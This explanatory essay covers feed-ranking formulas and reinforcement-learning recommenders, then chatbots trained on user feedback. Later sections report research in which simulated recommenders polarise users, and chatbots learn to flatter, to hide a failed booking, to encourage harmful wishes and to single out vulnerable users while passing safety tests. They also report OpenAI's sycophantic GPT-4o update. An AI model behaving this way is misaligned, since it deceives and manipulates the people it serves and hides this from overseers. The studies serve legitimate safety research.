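Facebook's attempts to limit harmful content were also weakened by the lack of an upper limit on post scores, which a data scientist discovered in 2019. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached as much as a billion. Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged harmful, but a post with a billion points would still have half a billion, far more than the average. The simple sum can't produce scores that high, so the formula in use must have contained more than the leaked point scale.

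### Which weights Facebook cut

In 2018 Facebook lowered the weight of an emoji reaction from five likes to four. In 2019 employees proposed weighting anger less than love, but managers rejected the idea because they didn't want to distinguish between emotions. In 2020 Facebook reduced the weight of all reactions to 1.5, and in September it set anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. It also cut the weight of reshares to 1.5 and stopped counting single-character comments.

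After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. According to one of the documents, users were as active as before, which suggests that Facebook had gained little from the earlier delay. These findings are stronger evidence than the parties' complaints because Facebook changed a weight and measured the result, though it was adjusting other weights at around the same time.

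The change wouldn't alter the order of the two posts in the table. With anger at zero, the angry post still scores 0.65 and the photo 0.35. The photo would come first only if a substantial comment were worth less than 10 likes. Narayanan suspects the 2020 changes may even have backfired, because comments kept a high weight while reshares didn't, and divisive posts reliably get comments. He adds that nobody can confirm this without more internal documents.

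Facebook removed downstream MSI for political and health posts in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg about extending the change. She wrote afterwards that he was open to a test, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook was more willing to act in countries it considered at risk of violence. Employees wrote in an internal post that they had demoted posts far down a chain of reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, and that this reduced inflammatory content.

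Facebook disputed the significance of these findings. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was no "sea change", since likes, comments and shares already counted before 2018, and that the company had tested several versions before launch. Another spokesman, Andy Stone, said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to deal with it. Stone's point about long-run trends is fair, but it doesn't rebut the narrower finding that the formula gave publishers and parties a reason to post angrier material. Randomised tests of ranked feeds are a better guide to the effect on users' politics than internal memos.

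In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that Facebook's changes over the next few years made news less visible. It tracked reactions to news posts and collected posts from 21 other pages, such as those of Walmart and the NFL.

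### How publishers and creators adapted

A ranking formula changes what people post as well as what they see. Facebook often gave new features a very high weight so that people would adopt them, and people who wanted an audience soon noticed. Live video could count up to 600 times as much as other posts, which helped several poor-quality videos spread extremely fast. People also posted comments of just "yes" or a full stop, because each comment had counted for as much as 15 likes.

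Publishers could seek reactions through their choice of content. A former social media producer at Fox News said the network would "intentionally post content that would be divisive and elicit a lot of comments". Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that found that, after the MSI change, articles on abortion, religion and guns had risen and Fox News drew nearly twice as many angry reactions as anyone else.

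To model the incentive, suppose a publisher chooses how much quality q and how much bait b to put into a post, where bait is anything that attracts reactions but makes the post worse to read. The post's engagement is q + kb, where k is the reward for bait. The reader's value is q − b, and she stops reading this publisher if that value is negative. The publisher's effort is q²/2 + b²/2, and its profit is engagement minus effort.

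If ranking does not reward bait (k = 0), the publisher chooses q = 1 and b = 0, and the reader gets a value of 1. If k = 0.5, the publisher adds 0.5 units of bait and the reader's value falls to 0.5. If k = 2, the publisher would prefer 2 units of bait and 1 unit of quality, but the reader would leave. To keep her, the publisher must match bait with quality, so q = b and its profit is 3b − b², which is highest at b = 1.5.

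Compared with no reward, quality rises by half and engagement rises from 1 to 4.5, but the value the reader gets falls to zero. Publishers raise quality along with bait because quality keeps the reader from leaving. A platform that checked only quality, or only engagement, would conclude that its ranking was a success.

The model assumes that the reader knows what she is getting before she clicks. If she discovers the bait only afterwards, the publisher has less reason to invest in quality. The model also treats publishers as identical, whereas according to the November 2018 Facebook memo, some would "do the right thing" and others would maximise profits at their audience's expense. When ranking rewards the profit-maximisers, the other publishers lose reach even if they never change what they post.

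### TikTok and the swipe

Likes, comments and reshares all require a user to act. Most of the time she doesn't, and in a feed that shows several posts on the screen at once, the system can infer little from her inaction. She may have read a post with interest, disliked it or never looked at it.

TikTok, which ByteDance launched in 2016, largely avoids this problem by showing one video at a time across the whole screen. Each video starts automatically, and the user swipes to see the next one. The time before she swipes measures her response to that video, so leaving after two seconds gives the system different information from watching to the end. The system gets a signal for every video it shows her, including those she would never have bothered to rate.

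Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves a record of over half a million videos. Bad recommendations also matter less on TikTok because users can swipe past a dull video in a second or two. On most platforms people engage with less than 1% of recommended posts, and even on TikTok the figure is just over 5%.

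TikTok's documentation describes watching a video to the end as a strong signal. Completion and watch time can favour different videos. If a viewer watches all of a 10-second clip and 40 seconds of a one-minute video, the longer video has four times the watch time, but only the clip counts as complete. Narayanan thinks this may be why videos under 15 seconds still dominated TikTok after the company allowed longer ones.

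These signals have the drawback of capturing impulse. Narayanan imagines a user who swipes past a doctor talking about flu shots because the doctor doesn't fit the stereotype, then lingers on an angry video and later regrets watching it. A user has to decide to tap an angry emoji, but with full-screen video a moment's hesitation is enough to affect what the feed shows next.

TikTok also gives creators less control over who sees their work. On a network, a creator can build a following that sees most new posts, but follower count matters much less on TikTok, and creators have to win an audience for each video separately. Narayanan cites a 2022 study in which the top fifth of an account's videos got 76% of its views, and the most popular video had on average 64 times the views of the median one. Creators can cope by posting more often, even at lower quality, and hoping that a few videos do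 well each month.

### What X and TikTok have disclosed

Outsiders know Facebook's weights mainly because of a leak, but Twitter published its own in March 2023. Messing read the release as counting a reply as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answers as much as 75. Li and Gao give a reply half the weight that Messing does, so they may be describing a different version of the file. Jeff Allen, who posted the formula on the day of the release, called it very similar to Facebook's MSI.

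Twitter's 2023 formula apparently didn't predict whether a user would linger on a tweet. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* praised this omission because people often stare at trashy posts that they would never share. By May 2026, X was also predicting lingering, which moved it some way towards TikTok's approach.

X first published the code for its current ranking system in January 2026, and Elon Musk promised updates every four weeks (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*). In May X published a description with the formula but no values for the weights. On 13 August it released the working weights, in which copying a post's link counts for 40 times as much as a like (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). X also introduced a tool that shows users whether it has limited the visibility of their posts (PCWPlus,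 *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat*).

Publishing code doesn't prove that a company runs it. In July, Musk said X would eventually open its entire codebase and invite outside reviewers to check that it matched the live system (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026).

The releases do let outsiders track changes in the weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code from around the start of December, the X user Mick lists a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for a predicted tap on "not interested", down from −43.2 in August. At those values, a 1% chance of a "not interested" tap cancels a 79% chance of a like. Mick also found labels for posts that fish for replies. According to X's notes, those posts should lose their reply points, but Mick couldn't confirm that the penalty was active.

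TikTok has been less open, though its documentation lists some of the signals it uses, and *Monolith*, a paper by ByteDance's engineers, describes their training system. Narayanan wrote in 2023 that less was known about TikTok's algorithm than about those of other major platforms, but that it appeared to combine likes, comments and play time in much the same way.

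## Optimising one user's sequence of visits, 2018 to 2026

The scoring formulas at Facebook, X and TikTok mostly predict how a user will react to the post in front of her. From 2018, engineers at YouTube, Facebook and other companies described systems that also account for what she does later. These systems used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a sequence of actions. The method had already worked well in games and robotics, and AI companies later used it to train chatbots on users' feedback.

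### Counting the next visit

In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) describe recommendation at YouTube as a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The state is what the system knows about a user at the time, such as her viewing history, her responses to earlier recommendations and the time of day. The action is the page of videos it shows her, and the reward is the engagement that follows, for example minutes watched. The state then changes, partly because of what she saw, and the system chooses again. Its rule for choosing is called a policy.

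The objective is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and E means the average over everything the user might do. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, from not at all at γ = 0 to as much as immediate rewards at γ = 1. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) starts from the same objective.

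Suppose a system can show a user one of two pages. Option X keeps her for 30 minutes today and leaves a 0.5 chance that she returns for another 30, for an expected total of 30 + 0.5 × 30 = 45 minutes. Option Y keeps her for only 20 minutes today but leaves a 0.9 chance of the same return visit, for an expected total of 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 47 minutes. A ranker that maximises time in the current visit picks X, while one that maximises total time across both visits picks Y. Both count only minutes and don't measure whether she is glad she came back.

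That comparison used no discount, and the choice of discount can decide what the user sees. With a discount factor γ, X is worth 30 + 15γ and Y is worth 20 + 27γ, so Y wins only if γ is above about 0.83. Because the gaps between visits vary, Ie and colleagues made the discount depend on elapsed time. If a reward loses 10% of its value per day, Y still wins when the user returns the next day (44.3 against 43.5), but X wins by a fraction of a minute when the user returns a day later than that.

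### YouTube's recommenders

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that YouTube was already using as one of several programs that pick candidate videos. The system gives each of millions of videos a probability that depends on the user's state. Training uses REINFORCE, an algorithm that raises a video's probability in proportion to all the reward that followed it. Videos the user didn't click earn no reward. Unlike in YouTube's 2016 model, a video gets credit for what the user watched afterwards.

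YouTube can't try out millions of bad recommendations on its users the way a program can play millions of rounds of a game against itself, so its system has to learn mostly from records of what older recommenders showed. This creates a bias, because a video they showed often will have collected a lot of reward even if it is mediocre.

Chen and colleagues demonstrated the problem with ten imaginary videos worth 1 to 10 points, where the old policy showed the worst ones most often. Without a correction, the new policy learned to show mostly middling videos and gave the best one a probability of only about 4.5%. The correction weights each record by the new policy's probability of showing the video divided by the old policy's. If the new policy would show a video ten times as often as the old one did, each record of that video counts ten times. With this correction, the new policy learned to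 show the best video.

These weights can become very large because a full correction multiplies the ratio for each recommendation by the ratios for all the later ones. Ten ratios of 2 multiply to 1,024, so a few unusual users could dominate the training. Chen and colleagues dropped the later ratios and capped the remaining one at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 150, viewing time fell by 0.52%.

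The gains in live tests were modest. Adding some randomly varied recommendations to the training data raised viewing time by 0.07%. The correction for old data had no significant effect on viewing time, though people watched 0.53% more videos. Accounting for YouTube showing many videos at once raised viewing time by 0.85% and slightly reduced the number of videos watched. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these gains can't simply be added up, because each improved version became the control for the next test.

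These tests also provide little evidence about how much looking further ahead helps. Both versions in each test used the same reward, so the tests compared ways of learning from old data. The "long term" reward also covered only 4 to 10 hours.

Ie and colleagues ran a better test of the longer horizon with SlateQ, a system that estimates each video's long-term value, the engagement expected if the user clicks on it, including on later visits. Suppose a user watches a video for 10 minutes and then sees a page with two videos. One has a 60% share of the likely clicks and a value of 20 minutes, and the other has 40% and a value of 30. The page is worth 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 24 minutes, so the first video's training target is 10 + 24 = 34 minutes before discounting. Because each target includes the estimates for the next page, training gradually adds engagement from later visits to the values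 of the videos that led to them.

In a three-week live test on YouTube's homepage, the engineers replaced the ranker's estimate of immediate engagement with this long-term value and kept the other predictions, input data and neural network structure the same. Users in the test group had sessions with significantly more engagement time than users who got the existing ranker. This is good evidence that a longer horizon raises engagement, but engagement was both the target and the measure of success.

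### Choosing when and how to remind people

Notifications are well suited to long-term optimisation because almost any message has some chance of prompting a visit today, while the harm comes later, when the user starts ignoring messages or turns them off. A system that predicts only today's visit will tend to send too many.

Ie and colleagues note that Facebook had described several uses of reinforcement learning by 2018. One was push notifications, for which its Horizon system compared the long-run value of sending each candidate notification with the value of dropping it. A penalty for each message sent kept the volume down. In 2020 Facebook's engineers described a related system for controlling how often each person gets notifications.

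*Hi its Duo the AI behind the meme* describes the algorithm that Duolingo, the language-learning app, developed to choose which reminder to send. It is a bandit algorithm, a simpler relative of reinforcement learning that repeatedly chooses from the same options and learns which work best. Here, success meant a completed lesson. Duolingo trained the algorithm on about 200 million reminders and later released data that record whether each user responded within two hours.

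Duolingo sent some reminders only to people with long streaks, who would probably have practised anyway. To avoid overestimating the effect of those messages, it compared each message only with others sent to the same type of learner. It also found that a message works better when it is new to the learner. An ordinary bandit algorithm would find the best reminder and send it every day, so the engineers penalised recently used ones, and the penalty faded along the same forgetting curve that the app uses for vocabulary. Within weeks, more learners were completing lessons more often, including tens of thousands of new learners who came back.

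The best message also depends on how active the user already is. Yan's *Push Notifications* describes a comparison of generic suggestions with insights based on a user's own data. Generic suggestions produced more activity overall, but among very active users they reduced activity, while personal insights increased it.

### Pinterest's retention trials

On Pinterest, people browse and save images called Pins. In 2025 and 2026, its engineers published trials aimed at retention, meaning whether users come back. Retention is hard to train on directly because a user may return days later, after seeing hundreds of Pins, and nobody knows which of them brought her back.

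In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) used a narrower signal: whether a user saved a Pin and then went back to it, either by viewing it in their own collection the same day or by tapping it within a week. They trained the ranking model to predict this and added the prediction to the usual weighted sum. The trial ran from 29 April to 26 June 2025 with about 12 million users in each group. Taps on saved Pins within a week rose 1.18%, and the number of active users rose about 0.1%.

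Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, tested three more rewards on Pinterest's home feed, each with 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks. Their ideal objective is a discounted sum of return visits, but they instead look for behaviour within a session that predicts return visits, and reward that.

| Trial | What the ranking rewarded | Active users | Time in app |
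|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Saving a Pin and returning to it | +0.10% | +0.39% |
| Wang and colleagues | Saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session | +0.1% (weekly) | +0.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | Fewer Pins opened and quickly abandoned | Positive trend | +0.35% |
| Wang and colleagues | Engagement outside the user's known interests | No figure given | +0.15% |

These effects are small: Jiang and colleagues report that the number of distinct active users rose by 0.08%, or at most about 9,600 people in a group of 12 million. The company still has reason to care, because the same percentage of the more than 500 million users this part of Pinterest serves would be up to 400,000 people. The trials measured improvements to a system that engineers had already tuned for years, so they don't show how much the whole system affects users' habits.

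Neither team used reinforcement learning in the strict sense. Wang and colleagues say it is hard to train and to transfer between parts of the app. They chose their signals by studying users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks, and the team used a model to predict which ones from a single day's behaviour. Given one user who made this change and one who didn't, the model ranked the first higher 65 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Users who saved Pins or followed long trails from one Pin to the next were more likely to make the change. Those who skimmed many topics were less likely to, once the team adjusted for how much each person had seen.

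The retention rewards also had side effects. Wang and colleagues first tested the penalty for abandoned Pins on any Pin that a user closed within a second. The home feed's overall metrics improved, but over a longer period, retention and engagement worsened among less regular users. The team lowered the limit to half a second for those users, and the trend turned positive. In the 2025 trial, people saved more Pins on beauty, architecture and entertainment but fewer on health and finance. Users had saved health Pins fairly often but rarely went back to them. A Pin earned no reward if someone saved an exercise routine and then did it from memory, though that person may have benefited more than someone who kept returning to a picture of a kitchen.

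### Gaining by changing the user

A system whose reward depends on what a user does next month can increase that reward by finding things she will like then or by changing what she likes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe this problem for a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by making better predictions or by ending up with users who are easier to predict, either because their interests have changed or because the less predictable ones have left.

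A short-sighted system has little incentive to do the second, because the benefit comes only later. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive "hidden" and show that it can return without any change to the reward. In one test, a program chose between two moves each round, one of which gained it half a point immediately but lost it a full point in the next round. Programs trained to consider only the current round took the half point, as intended. The researchers then trained many copies side by side, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best. The surviving programs often passed up the half point and so avoided the later loss, even though each was still trained only on immediate reward.

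They found a similar effect in a simulated news site, where showing an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article visited less. Selecting the best recommenders made predictions more accurate but also made readers' interests drift faster and further. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, so the finding is only that selection increased it. They tested a possible fix, which was to keep moving the programs between separate copies of the environment so that none benefited from its own earlier moves. This worked in the simple test but failed on the news site.

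Companies do something similar when they run A/B tests and keep the winning versions. Even if every ranking model predicts only the next click, choosing among models by their effect on retention can favour one that changes users in a profitable way. This is an inference from the simulation, and selection through A/B tests is much slower and noisier.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses the term "user tampering" for a system that manipulates a user's opinions through its recommendations to raise long-term engagement. In its example, two students have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The system's records for them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Her interest affects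 the system's reward without appearing in its data, and recommendations can change that interest. A system that optimises long-term engagement can therefore learn to increase its reward by changing her interest, without explicitly representing her opinions.

They use a simulation to test whether a recommender would do this. The recommender shows each user 30 articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for either of the others. Showing her a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one therefore immediately loses 0.3 expected clicks. Following research on polarisation, they assume that articles from the other side make her more attached to her own. With 20 recommendations still to come, all left-wing, the recommender gains clicks overall if that one article raises her chance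 of clicking on them by more than 1.5 percentage points.

The trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence identifying which side the user was on. If she was left-wing, it spent the second quarter mainly showing her right-wing content, then used the second half to show her the left-wing content she now wanted even more. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It didn't use the strategy on centrists, since they had no such effect to exploit, but it did use it on types of user that weren't in its training.

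A simple alternative, which recommended at random for the first third and then stuck with the most successful source, earned a similar reward. Polarising users therefore added little reward, but repeated training kept leading to the polarising strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a reason for more concern. It could also mean that a company able to detect the strategy would lose little by forbidding it.

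Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to measure and limit such changes. Their simulated users became more predictable when their tastes moved towards certain points, which made them more profitable to serve. The researchers scored the recommendations by the users' current tastes and again by the tastes they had started with:

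| Recommender | Engagement (current tastes) | Score by initial tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-horizon recommender got about 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its recommendations had a slightly negative value when judged by the users' original tastes. The short-sighted recommender also shifted tastes, though less. The penalised version was also rewarded for recommendations that suited the users' original tastes, and for ones that suited the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. It got about 30% less engagement than the unpenalised version, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but that few companies would accept voluntarily.

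The researchers acknowledge that original tastes are an imperfect standard. Someone who discovers jazz through a recommender has changed her tastes, but most people wouldn't call that manipulation. The researchers therefore use random recommendations as a rough estimate of how tastes would change without the system's influence.

### What happens outside simulations

All three demonstrations of systems changing users come from simulations in which the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting where the incentive would be visible, and wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. The live tests at YouTube and Pinterest show that rewarding a system for users' later behaviour can increase use. They didn't measure whether users' tastes or opinions changed, so they don't show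 whether tampering occurred.

Real systems may be worse at this than simulated ones, because the simulated recommenders could practise on the same few types of user thousands of times, and the effects they exploited were consistent. Pinterest's engineers struggled to predict which users would become more active, even with hundreds of thousands of examples. A small effect on someone's opinions would be even harder to detect, although a system with billions of records might learn to exploit it without anyone noticing.

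Longer horizons can also favour satisfaction, which is the main reply to the worry. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people stop visiting a platform once they expect their sessions to leave them worse off, so a platform that counts return visits has a reason to avoid such sessions. The Pinterest trials partly fit this. After the team adjusted the penalty for abandoned Pins, users hid and reported fewer Pins, and the reward for new interests led slightly more people to use Pinterest for more than one kind of thing.

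Ie and colleagues found support for the reply in a simulation where each item had a quality score. In one version, the long-horizon method they later tested on YouTube raised engagement by 2% over a ranker that optimised only immediate engagement, and it also improved average quality from −0.51 to −0.42. But a system that maximises engagement will favour quality only to the extent that quality brings people back. In another comparison, a method that chose slightly higher-quality items got less engagement, so it was worse by the system's objective.

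A return visit is also weak evidence of satisfaction, because people can come back out of habit. Wang and colleagues found that users return sooner after longer sessions, and they treat longer sessions and quicker returns as steps towards retention. A user who keeps opening the app against her own intentions would show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues call the trail from one Pin to the next a "rabbit hole", and one of their rewards increases as the user saves and downloads more along it.

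## Chatbots trained and selected on users' responses, 2022 to 2026

YouTube and Pinterest rewarded their recommenders for later visits, but those recommenders could only choose among existing videos and images. A chatbot writes its own replies, so a similar reward can affect every sentence the user reads.

### Choosing the reply that keeps people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made its chatbots more engaging. AI companies often pay people to compare a chatbot's replies and train the chatbot on their choices. Chai considered this slow and expensive, and used its customers' behaviour instead.

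The system used a language model with 6 billion parameters to write replies and a much smaller reward model to score them. Chai had trained the language model further on novels, because ordinary conversation data made it bland. For each message from a user, the language model wrote four replies. The reward model predicted how well users would receive each reply, and the user saw only the one with the highest score.

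The score was a probability:

R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, conversation so far)

Here r is a draft reply, and y is 1 if the reply is engaging and 0 if it isn't. Chai tried several ways of labelling past replies as engaging or not. In one, a reply was labelled engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it, so in a conversation with ten replies, all but the last two were labelled engaging. In another, a reply was labelled not engaging if the user pressed the button for a different one. Star ratings were less useful, because 84.3% of rated replies got the top score. YouTube had the same problem with its video ratings in 2009.

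A small increase in the chance that a user responds to each reply can make conversations much longer. If that chance is 90%, the average conversation has 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 replies. At 92% it has 12.5, a quarter more.

Chai tested three reward models on new users for 30 days and compared each with the same chatbot without a reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
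|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative. If 10% of the comparison group were still active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would raise that share to about 13%. The increase is still far larger than the retention gains at Pinterest, probably in part because Chai was improving a fairly crude chatbot.

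The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. Users who ask for a different reply are complaining about the first one, so avoiding complaints seems to have brought more people back than prolonging the chat did. This gives some support to the view that a company that wants users to return has a reason to satisfy them. But Irvine and colleagues assume that people who talk longer and come back are enjoying themselves, and they didn't measure whether users were glad they had spent the time.

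In other tests, conversations became up to 70% longer. Ten times as much user data added about 11 percentage points to the gain, while a reward model ten times as large added about 5. An app with more users therefore has an advantage in making its chatbot engaging, which brings in more data. The company planned to use this loop by alternately training the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations.

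### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Chai's reward model picked among replies without changing the model that wrote them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what could happen when feedback is also used to train the model. The researchers began with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through safety training. In each round, it talked to users simulated by another language model, which gave some replies a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the chatbot to produce more of what users had liked and less of what they had disliked, and repeated the process with the new version.

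They did this in four settings:

| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails out of the user's sight | Any reply that didn't mention the error | To claim the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
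| Advice on trying something harmful | Advice that led them to try it, because they then enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. The researchers found similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

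At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer an uncomfortable truth, so the researchers divided the users into two groups. A small group, whose background descriptions implied that they depended on the chatbot and were easily convinced, rewarded encouragement. Everyone else seemed independent and rewarded good advice. Even when the first group was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while advising the rest properly. This also happened when the descriptions didn't say that the vulnerable users were gullible.

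Suppose 98 of 100 users give a thumbs-up only to good advice, and the other two only to encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice earns 98 thumbs-up, and one that gives everyone encouragement earns two. Only a chatbot that treats the two groups differently can earn all 100. Doing so gains just two ratings over giving everyone good advice, but no other rating in the training data counts against it.

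The problem is hard to notice because about 98% of the conversations in a random sample would contain good advice. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Their harmful chatbots often scored no worse than the original chatbot, and the one that targeted 2% of users scored the same.

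The researchers then tried to prevent the behaviour by adding ordinary safety examples to the training data. This did little in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. It did improve safety test scores, so a developer relying on those scores could have concluded that the problem was under control.

Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking if they were sure they wanted to go to New York in this weather. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline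 ones that got through.

When the researchers let a trained chatbot write private notes before answering, the notes almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. The researchers acknowledge that such notes may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so the notes are weak evidence of intent. But they suggest that reading a model's notes won't reliably expose this kind of behaviour.

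No real users took part in these experiments. As in the recommender simulations, the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, and they call the harmful-advice setting unrealistic. They also gave the chatbot a description of each user, whereas a real chatbot usually has to infer who it is talking to from the conversation. They argue that the result requires only a small minority of real people to give this kind of feedback, which seems plausible. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which training on real people's ratings made a model better at persuading them that wrong answers were right.

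The researchers tried longer horizons, optimising over as many as ten steps of a conversation, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. They expect better training methods to change that.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

About five months after that paper, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update trained partly on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It withdrew the update within days.

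OpenAI trains ChatGPT by reinforcement learning with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update to GPT-4o, the default model at the time, added a reward based on users' ratings. The update also included fresher training data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

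*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, New York Times, 2025) describes how the company chose the update, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the model and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests on users, and a version known internally as HH did best. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

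HH did worse with Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. After what the company calls a "vibe check", the team thought HH was too inclined to prolong conversations and gave too much praise. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a sycophancy test, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh the testers' impressions against good test scores and users' apparent approval, and it decided to launch.

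OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Users complained immediately about the flattery, and one who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" got a reply saying the idea had potential. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

That previous version, known as GG, was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been sycophantic. But GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. It kept GG and didn't release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

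According to the Times, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, but in its own post, OpenAI attributed the flattery to a combination of changes. Neither account describes a test that removed only the new reward, so it's unclear how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

The episode is still better evidence than the simulations, because real users preferred the more sycophantic model and OpenAI counted this in the model's favour when testing it. The episode isn't evidence that a commercial chatbot has learned to single out vulnerable people. HH flattered so many users that they noticed over a weekend. If it had flattered only 2% of users, OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice.

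Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. It continued to track return visits. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that measuring usage had been controversial when the company began in early 2023, because researchers couldn't see why it mattered.

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman Hannah Wong said that the company also tracks return visits, which it takes as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. Return visits are some evidence of usefulness, since someone who keeps getting bad answers will probably try a competitor. But users also returned more often to HH, which OpenAI decided was a mistake, so a higher return rate can indicate either a more useful model or a more flattering one.

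In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo included the goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

### Why an A/B test works like a training step

As with feeds, a company that keeps whichever chatbot versions retain more users in A/B tests is optimising for retention. It does by hand roughly what reinforcement learning does automatically, which is to try changes and keep those that earn a reward.

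Chai selected among replies, choosing the best of four drafts, while OpenAI selected among whole models. If a company tests five versions of a model whose effects on retention vary at random, the version with the highest retention will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations above the typical version. If retention and sycophancy have a correlation of 0.5 across versions, the winner will also be about 0.6 standard deviations more sycophantic on average, even though nobody was selecting for sycophancy. This effect can accumulate if the company builds its next five versions from the winner.

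Selecting models by A/B test shapes them less strongly than training does. An A/B test gives one result for a whole model, while a model in training can learn from a vast number of individual ratings. Engineers can also choose only among the versions they have made, and at OpenAI those had already passed checks on intelligence and safety. Helpfulness also keeps people using a model, so many of the changes that survive testing will be real improvements.

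For these reasons, A/B tests probably explain only a small part of how chatbots behaved up to 2025. They will matter more if companies run more of them. In September 2025 OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes A/B testing software. HH also shows how the two processes can combine. Training on users' ratings probably made some versions more flattering, and the A/B test then favoured one of them.

### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

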